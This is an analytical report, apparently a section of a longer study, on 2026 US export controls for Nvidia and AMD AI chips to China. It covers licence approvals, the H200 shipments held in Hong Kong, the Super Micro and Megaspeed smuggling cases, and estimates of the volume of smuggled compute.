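Exporters asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list doesn't prohibit exports, and some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent was not one of them, as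 McGuire noted in January that the Pentagon already listed it.

BIS may have rushed its approvals of H200 exports to China. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, had pressed staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies.

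In November 2026 several outlets reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 sales to a company with a vacant office in Beijing. The story comes from a New York Times investigation, which a Turkish newspaper republished as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026). The company, New Matrix, was 17 months old. Its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's directory did not list it. The reporters found little evidence in China that the company existed.

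Mills describes an approval of chip sales to New Matrix, but the original report by Swanson and colleagues describes permission to build Nvidia's chips into AI computers. New Matrix would then be part of the supply chain and not necessarily the final user. Its connection to a blacklisted fund is also indirect. Mills, summarising the Times, says that Chinese corporate records tie New Matrix's owners to Wise Road Capital, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in 2024 for allegedly helping Beijing acquire sensitive chip companies. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that a second cleared firm has similar problems.

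None of this proves that anyone diverted a chip. A company can work somewhere other than its registered address, and AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes that the reporting gives no chip count for New Matrix. The House committee said that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts", but its announcement names none of them.

The text of the rules left some room for this approval. Most of the promises about security and screening concern the "ultimate consignee" (the final customer), so they don't seem to bind a company that only assembles servers. The rule excludes parties on the Entity List, but a fund's listing doesn't automatically cover companies connected to its owners. The administration had also shelved the rule that would have extended listings to majority-owned firms.

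Even so, the larger failure was in administration. Case-by-case review lets officials refuse an application for any good reason, including an empty registered office. Reporters found the office empty by visiting it. BIS could at least have asked for evidence of a working factory before it approved anything. McGuire could fairly reply that the old presumption of denial would have kept New Matrix out without anyone visiting Beijing, and that an agency with fewer than 600 staff should not have taken on this much vetting.

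### What reached China

In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

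Hong Kong was an obvious place to keep them, since US export rules treat it as part of China while Beijing handles it separately from the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting there, two people told Reuters, whose report appears in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If "several" means between three and six, the numbers shrink like this:

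| Stage | Chips | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters applied to send | 3.4 million | 100% |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | 26% |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 | 18% |
| Large internet companies obtained | 30,000 to 60,000 | 1 to 2% |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and AiSeek puts H200 sales to China in the previous quarter at under 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If the $2.4 billion covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for $4,000, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. At a more plausible $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the two sources may have been wrong. The conclusion about the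 mainland holds either way, because even at the H20's price of about $12,000, the quarter's sales would come to 200,000 chips, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved.

McGuire's figures imply a baseline of 400,000 domestic chips. Against that baseline, 30,000 to 60,000 H200s would raise China's new compute by about 8 to 15 percent, compared with 250 percent for the full million H200s. How many of the 30,000 to 60,000 are running is unknown.

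Beijing's restrictions explain most of that gap. BIS left about 2.5 million of the requested chips unapproved, but approving them would have made little difference while Beijing was holding back chips that already had American licences. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s by January and needed more computing power all year, so lack of demand is a poor explanation. Washington's own reviews and the tariff probably contributed to the slow start.

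On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had no current plans to resume. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress gave no reason for the halt. The closest to an explanation came from Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, who said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

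Beijing's refusal complicates the arguments on both sides of the American debate. It supports ITIF's view that China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but it also means that lifting the American ban did little to stop China from pursuing that goal. McGuire had read Beijing's 2025 ban on the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. Beijing was then offered the much better H200 and still kept most of those chips out, although it may be holding out for Blackwell.

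A looser export rule raises access only if the buyer's government lets the goods in. In the algebra from the first section, Washington reduced *r*, the share of compute that its rules forbid, while Beijing reduced *D*, the amount that Chinese buyers would acquire without American rules. Beijing can reverse its reduction quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, admitting them would add one and a half times the domestic output that McGuire's estimate implies for 2026, and Washington would have few ways to get them back.

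## Smuggled chips: the Super Micro case and the estimates of the total

Smugglers don't declare their chips, so every estimate of the trade starts from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. One New York prosecution accounts for half the compute in those cases. It involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. It thinks the true figure could be less than half or more than double that estimate.

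### The Super Micro case

Federal prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names the defendants: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name the company, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export law, and up to five years for each of two related conspiracies. Super Micro faces no charges and blames "three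 rogue individuals" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, ordered servers and passed them on to buyers in China, while false documents made it look like the final user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, and neither it nor the defendants had a licence to send them to China.

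Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only diversion that prosecutors quantify is at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China, which would mean between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. News reports tend to confuse purchases with diversions and describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

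Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion covers about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100e. That is roughly $31,000 a chip. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of hardware left for China in about three weeks, which at the same price and mix would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. The Financial Times had found that about 44,000 H100e entered China during the three months when the H20 was off sale. The two periods overlap, so this one scheme could account for much of the newspaper's total.

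As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and to undermine the audits, and that the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. When Super Micro's auditors visited a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025, the $510 million of servers had been gone for about three months. The Commerce Department made its own check that December.

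This was a failure of enforcement, since the trade was already illegal, but hiring more compliance staff might not have prevented it. The people checking the orders worked for the same company as the people accused of arranging them, one of whom sat on its board. A government inspector is independent of the company, but the first one in the published account arrived seven months too late.

A different rule might also have helped. Under the November 2026 licence requirement for parts of Southeast Asia, a government official would review a buyer like Company-1 before its first order, if Company-1 was in one of the countries covered. The official would still have to look closely, and the approval for New Matrix, with its unfinished office in Beijing, suggests that officials might not.

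Jensen Huang told the Senate in December that Nvidia found diversion hard to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That fits the alleged route quite well, since Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which sold to Company-1, which supplied the Chinese buyers. But the alleged organisers were at Super Micro, Nvidia's direct customer.

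Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a wider indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei Shao, the owner of a Chinese electronics company, who allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Shao and Chang are fugitives. Liaw is awaiting trial, which the court has moved from November to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty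 in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

### Operation Gatekeeper and Earthmade

Most other known cases are far smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas. It said that the company Hao Global and its owner had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and that both had pleaded guilty. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million. Much of the rest was presumably failed attempts, so the value in a press release can be much higher than the value of the chips that arrived.

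The EarthMade indictment followed in the autumn of 2026. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade, a computer supplier near Los Angeles, of sending more than $300 million of restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy over 1,000 servers, which would hold about 8,500 chips at the usual eight per server.

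The Earthmade case is a useful check on the estimates because the indictment came nearly two years after the shipments ended in 2024. Epoch AI's list of known cases, published in April 2026, does not include it. Anyone estimating the total that spring had to allow for Earthmade and any similar cases without knowing about them.

### The published estimates

Grunewald and Fist made the first careful attempt, in their CNAS paper. They estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. (A 90 percent interval is a range that the estimators think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.) The top of that range is 40 times the bottom. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, took the CNAS figure as a starting point and projected it through 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is the newest and covers the same two years. Epoch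 AI lists the three side by side, with these medians and 90 percent intervals:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Through 2025, H100e | None | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

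Epoch AI's figures are higher than CNAS's mainly because it assumes the smuggled chips were more powerful. For 2024, it estimates that about 83 percent were from the H100's generation, while CNAS put the share at about 67 percent, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were Blackwells, each with roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s.

The mix of chips also explains much of the growth in smuggled compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total compute tripled. The average smuggled chip was therefore much more powerful in 2025.

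### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, one starting from chips that left the legal supply chain and the other from chips on sale in China. Both use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates the total to show how much the totals vary.

The diversion estimate starts with twelve cases from indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro case makes up 141,000 of that, and chips that Megaspeed imported and reporters could not account for make up another 111,000. The other ten cases, the smallest of which involved a college student with six A100s, total about 30,000.

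Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case. The middle of each range is about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add 30,000, for a total of about 191,000. Because allegations can also be false or exaggerated, the model multiplies this total by a general accuracy factor with a median of 80 percent, which lowers the estimate for the known cases to about 150,000 H100e.

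The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has found. Epoch AI's median estimate is that investigators and reporters have uncovered about 25 percent of all smuggled compute, which would make the true total about four times the known amount. Its 90 percent range for this detection rate is 10 to 80 percent in the main text, but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

| Share detected | Total (150,000 divided by the share) | Compute nobody has found | Undiscovered schemes the size of Super Micro's |
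|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e | 1.35 million | About ten |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e | 450,000 | About three |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 40,000 | Less than one |

The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the table, reproduces almost all of that interval.

The other inputs affect the total much less than the detection rate does. If the detection rate stays at 25 percent, moving the accuracy discount across its whole range, from 61 to 94 percent, raises the total only from about 470,000 to 720,000. Uncertainty about how much of the hardware reached China matters more. At the same detection rate, the total is about 320,000 if half of the Super Micro servers and none of the Megaspeed chips arrived, and about 900,000 if everything did. The larger figure is nearly three times the smaller,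 compared with a factor of eight for the detection rate.

### Counting the sellers

The resale approach uses evidence from sellers inside China. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000.

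From this evidence Epoch AI, following CNAS, assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers will have imported chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors, so dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 146,000.

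Because there was less reporting for 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also raises its upper limit on one vendor's sales during the H20 stop to a rate of 40,000 chips a year, because Gate of the Era had sales of almost $400 million during the stop. At the average price of the chips that the Financial Times found, that would be around 9,600 chips in three months, or about 38,000 a year, which is three times the upper limit that the 2024 data had suggested.

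The resale estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It also provides a rough check on the detection rate. If 700,000 H100e were smuggled and the known cases account for 150,000, investigators have found about 21 percent, close to the 25 percent that Epoch AI assumed. But the ends of the interval correspond to detection rates of 65 percent and 7 percent, so the check can't rule out much.

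### How well the estimate stands up

Epoch AI based its 25 percent figure on detection rates for other crimes. It cites rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, and prefers these to figures for drug smuggling because financial crimes leave records. An investigator who catches a repeat offender can use the accounts to find earlier shipments. This is a sensible reason to think that more smuggling is detected than intercepted, but it doesn't support a particular number.

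There are reasons to think the true detection rate is higher. The calculation depends on the share of smuggled compute that has been discovered, which can be very different from the share of smugglers caught. Large schemes attract attention because they need big orders, warehouses and bank transfers. Two of the twelve known cases account for 89 percent of the known compute. If the whole trade is similarly concentrated, investigators could have missed most smugglers and still know about most of the chips.

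Other evidence points to a lower detection rate. Tax inspectors can demand records from suspects at home, but American investigators have no powers in the country where smuggled chips end up, and the buyers there have broken no local law. Cases also take time to surface. Earthmade took nearly two years, and if others take as long, much of the smuggling from 2025 will not become public until 2027. Still, a 25 percent rate implies 450,000 H100e of undetected smuggling, equivalent to more than 50 cases the size of Earthmade. The top of Epoch AI's range is harder to believe, because it would mean that about 7 percent of the world's AI compute had gone to China illegally and that prosecutors and reporters had missed roughly nine-tenths of it.

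Most of the allegations in the list of known cases are untested in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the Super Micro conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China, and Liaw still denies the charges. The accuracy discount is meant to account for this uncertainty, but its 80 percent figure is also a judgement.

The December indictment suggests that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. When Epoch AI made its list, Megaspeed and Company-1 looked like separate companies with separate suppliers, so it added their chips together. Prosecutors now say that the Super Micro defendants were supplying Megaspeed and its customers. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Super Micro total, the round-number estimate at 25 percent detection would fall from 600,000 to about 430,000 H100e. Complete overlap seems unlikely, because Super Micro says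 that it cut Megaspeed off in February 2025 and most of the missing chips seem to be newer Blackwells. Epoch AI had also treated the claim that chips bought for Megaspeed went to China as anything from certain to false. The indictment makes that claim more likely, which would push the estimate back up.

For the resale route, multiplying the number of sellers by what each claims to sell could count the same chip two or three times. Dealers in a grey market often act as brokers, and several may offer the same shipment to different customers. Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate when they talk to a possible customer, or to a reporter posing as one.

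The three published estimates agree, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor count and most of its sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion route adds substantially new evidence, and half of that comes from the Super Micro case.

The final interval also looks too narrow. Epoch AI combines the routes by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion, and gets a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is above the lower ends of both separate ranges, 180,000 and 230,000, because an average is very low only when both draws are very low, which is rare if the two are unrelated. But both routes estimate the same quantity, partly from the same chips, since the Financial Times often came across Super Micro servers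 in the Chinese market. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median. A range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million would be better for someone unsure which route to trust.

Despite all this, smuggling is very unlikely to be trivial. Even a sceptic who accepts only what the Financial Times found, and assumes that it already includes the $510 million of Super Micro servers, would still count 44,000 H100e smuggled in a single quarter.

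### What a low or high total would mean

Epoch AI says that the known cases, nearly 300,000 H100e before any discount, equal about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself. This implies about 1.2 million H100e from those other sources. The smuggled share of China's compute then depends on the estimate:

| Smuggled through 2025 | Share of China's AI compute | Detection rate implied by 150,000 known |
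|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 19% | 52% |
| 660,000 H100e | 35% | 23% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 57% | 9% |

The middle column shows the most that perfect enforcement could have taken away, assuming that buyers could not replace the smuggled chips. If the low figure is right, China would have lost less than a fifth of its compute. The smuggled total would then be only slightly more than the 220,000 H100e that China bought legally as H20s through one gap in the thresholds. Investigators would also already know about half of the trade. Analysts like McGuire and Feith, who worry most about what the rules permit, would have the better case.

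At the high figure, smuggled chips would provide more compute than all legal and domestic sources combined, including China's A800s, H800s and H20s, which total between 470,000 and just over 1 million H100e. Tightening the thresholds would then do much less good, because much of what Washington banned would reach China anyway. Grunewald and Fist's case for putting enforcement first would also be very strong.

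The median estimate of 660,000 is within the range for Nvidia's compliant chips. On the best available estimate, gaps in the rules and failures to enforce them have let through similar amounts of compute since 2022, but both figures are too uncertain to tell which let through more.

In 2025 alone, smuggling probably supplied much more computing power than legal sales, because legal sales had mostly ended by April. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in its last quarter before the stop equal about 56,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled over the year is 480,000 H100e, and the low end of its interval is 189,000. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running models, those H20s equal about 460,000 H100s, roughly the same as the smuggled chips. So by the end of 2025, at least for training, stricter enforcement could have reduced foreign access to compute more than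 any further cut to legal chip sales.

It is unclear how much of that gain Washington could get. A low detection rate might mean that a few more investigators would quickly find several large schemes, or that smugglers hide well enough to evade a much bigger effort. Epoch AI also attributes some of the rise in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to the tighter rules.

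## Megaspeed: the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Its main known customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and US officials suspect that some of it went on to China. On 23 November 2026, US officials put Megaspeed on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion rather than a finding that diversion had happened. Two days later, AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) noted that nobody had found the company in breach of the rules. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

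### How a small company bought billions of dollars of chips

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its new name in March 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion worth of* describes it as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, controlled Megaspeed through a holding company until late 2023 and ran it until 2025.

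In October 2023 BIS announced the headquarters rule, which extended its licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Three weeks later, Alice Huang's holding company transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore entity, according to New York Times reporting cited by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after the transfer. The certification came in November, so the transfer probably happened just before the rule took effect on 17 November. That timing is consistent with an attempt to avoid the rule, but it doesn't prove a motive on its own.

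Megaspeed had no customers at that point and had never run a data centre, according to McGuire. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. It then committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within about a year, 60 times its assets.

Alibaba provided much of the money through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity. In return, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that data-centre firms often take prepayments like this.

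Reuters later reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records, which The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists in detail. They add up to $13.3 billion, but this includes loans, deposits and overlapping deals, so it overstates the company's business. The records show Apex deposits of about $3.45 million each for 1,055 computing systems in March 2025. That July the Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about $3.8 million each including extra parts. If the two kinds of system were similar, Alibaba's deposits covered around nine-tenths of the hardware's price. Megaspeed also ordered 2,248 H200 servers and agreed to provide Apex with the same number of "computing modules", so it seems to have bought at least some equipment specifically for Alibaba.

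### The 50,000 missing processors

The main evidence of diversion is a gap between two counts that Bloomberg published in December 2025 and Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, would be worth $1.7 billion at the average import value of $34,000 each.

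The import count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia's count is based on what its staff saw. The gap between the two counts therefore shows that Nvidia had not located a large part of the processors Megaspeed imported, but it doesn't show where they went.

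Some of the 50,000 chips could have been in storage until a data centre was ready. In August 2025, Megaspeed was negotiating for a 100-megawatt site in Malaysia that would not be ready until 2026. Other chips may have arrived after Nvidia's count or moved to a site that Nvidia had not visited. A chip that crossed from Malaysia to Indonesia could also appear in the customs records twice. Storage is unlikely to explain all 50,000, though, because a rental company loses money on every chip it leaves unused.

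Some newer evidence points towards China. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. One of the firms had offered a rack of the chips to a bank as collateral for a loan, and the filing gave a serial number. Sending Blackwells to China without a licence has always been illegal, so somebody probably broke the law. But the rack holds only 72 chips, and the filings don't show that it passed through Megaspeed. The serial number could show whether it did, if the manufacturer's records identify the original buyer.

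Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege a scheme to ship servers for Megaspeed and its customers to China. Megaspeed is not a defendant in that case, and no court has tested the allegation. The internal records Reuters saw do not show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

### When a Singapore company counts as Chinese

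Suppliers shipped chips to Megaspeed without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company. The headquarters rule clearly covers a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a Singapore company that belongs to a Chinese individual or depends on a Chinese customer for its money.

Accounts conflict over who was behind Megaspeed. Nvidia's spokesperson told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Having ties to China is different from being headquartered there. McGuire suspects that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company and wants investigators to find out whether Nvidia knew.

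BIS requires a licence when chips are "for" a company headquartered in China, such as Alibaba. If Alibaba's deposits covered most of a server's price before Megaspeed ordered it, a prosecutor could also argue that the server was for Alibaba from the start. The obvious defence is that Alibaba was only renting, which US rules generally allowed until BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that adding it to the Entity List was a mistake.

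BIS also made its rule harder to understand. In January 2025 it moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, which left exporters unsure whether the older headquarters requirement still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

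BIS clarified on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the license requirement had never stopped applying to Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere outside the United States. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement covered servers containing the chips as well as the chips alone.

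By then, Chinese companies had reportedly been buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that the total was probably in the hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*. That figure is one person's guess, but even 100,000 Blackwells would equal about 250,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China in 2025.

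If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, those purchases broke the rules. BIS still allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using their chips but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) pointed out, did not define the term. Crowell & Moring advised sellers to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever that customer operates. Such a check in November 2023 would have shown that Megaspeed's new owner had existed for only days.

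### Buying inside the United States

Aivres, a Californian server maker, can buy Nvidia chips without a licence because a sale inside the United States is not an export. It once shared the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, but changed it after the US government put Inspur companies on the Entity List in March 2023, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a Russian summary of a CBS News investigation. Aivres stayed off the list and had Nvidia's highest partner status.

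Its trade with Megaspeed worked in three steps:

1. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres in California, which was a domestic sale.
2. Aivres built them into servers and exported them to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The licence requirement depended on who was receiving the servers, and the recipient appeared to be Singaporean.
3. Megaspeed rented the servers to Alibaba over a network, which did not count as an export.

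None of these steps needed a licence if Megaspeed was what it appeared to be. Chinese companies owned the exporter and used the chips, but the chips never had to enter China.

Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, more than half of it computers with Blackwell chips, according to New York Times figures cited in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). Megaspeed's records list about $2.5 billion of orders from Aivres. If each server has eight chips and each Blackwell system has 72, the orders total about 70,000 processors, half of Megaspeed's known imports. Reuters could not confirm which orders Aivres filled.

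Megaspeed placed the largest of these orders, for $804 million, in July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. A supplier's "no sell" list doesn't achieve much if another customer can pass the same chips to a company on it.

Automatically adding a listed company's subsidiaries to the Entity List might not solve this. BIS (2025) suspended its rule on majority-owned firms for a year. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* describes that rule as reaching foreign affiliates, so the rule may never have covered a company in California. Nvidia can act without a rule, and told Reuters that it did not plan to sell to Aivres. But CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified a second Chinese-owned customer, RiCloud AI, which US authorities have not accused of any violation.

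### The slow investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation. Megaspeed went on the Entity List 17 months later.

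The New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce investigation had stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, and the Financial Times reported that the department had put off the listing. 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, collects these reports. The Commerce and Justice departments reject that account and call the handover to Justice a normal next step. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how Commerce handled the restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

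The official statement doesn't explain the long wait. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the June inspection, so the delay can't be explained by the need to avoid alerting a suspect, which is why investigators sometimes hold off on a public listing. A listing that summer could have blocked the $804 million order from Aivres, because the Entity List applies to every exporter. Singapore, which had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations, said it had received only "limited" help from American authorities despite repeated requests.

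### What Jensen Huang told Congress

House members questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Two days later, he admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving Nvidia systems into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had admitted it. He thought he had probably become aware of the smuggling around 2025.

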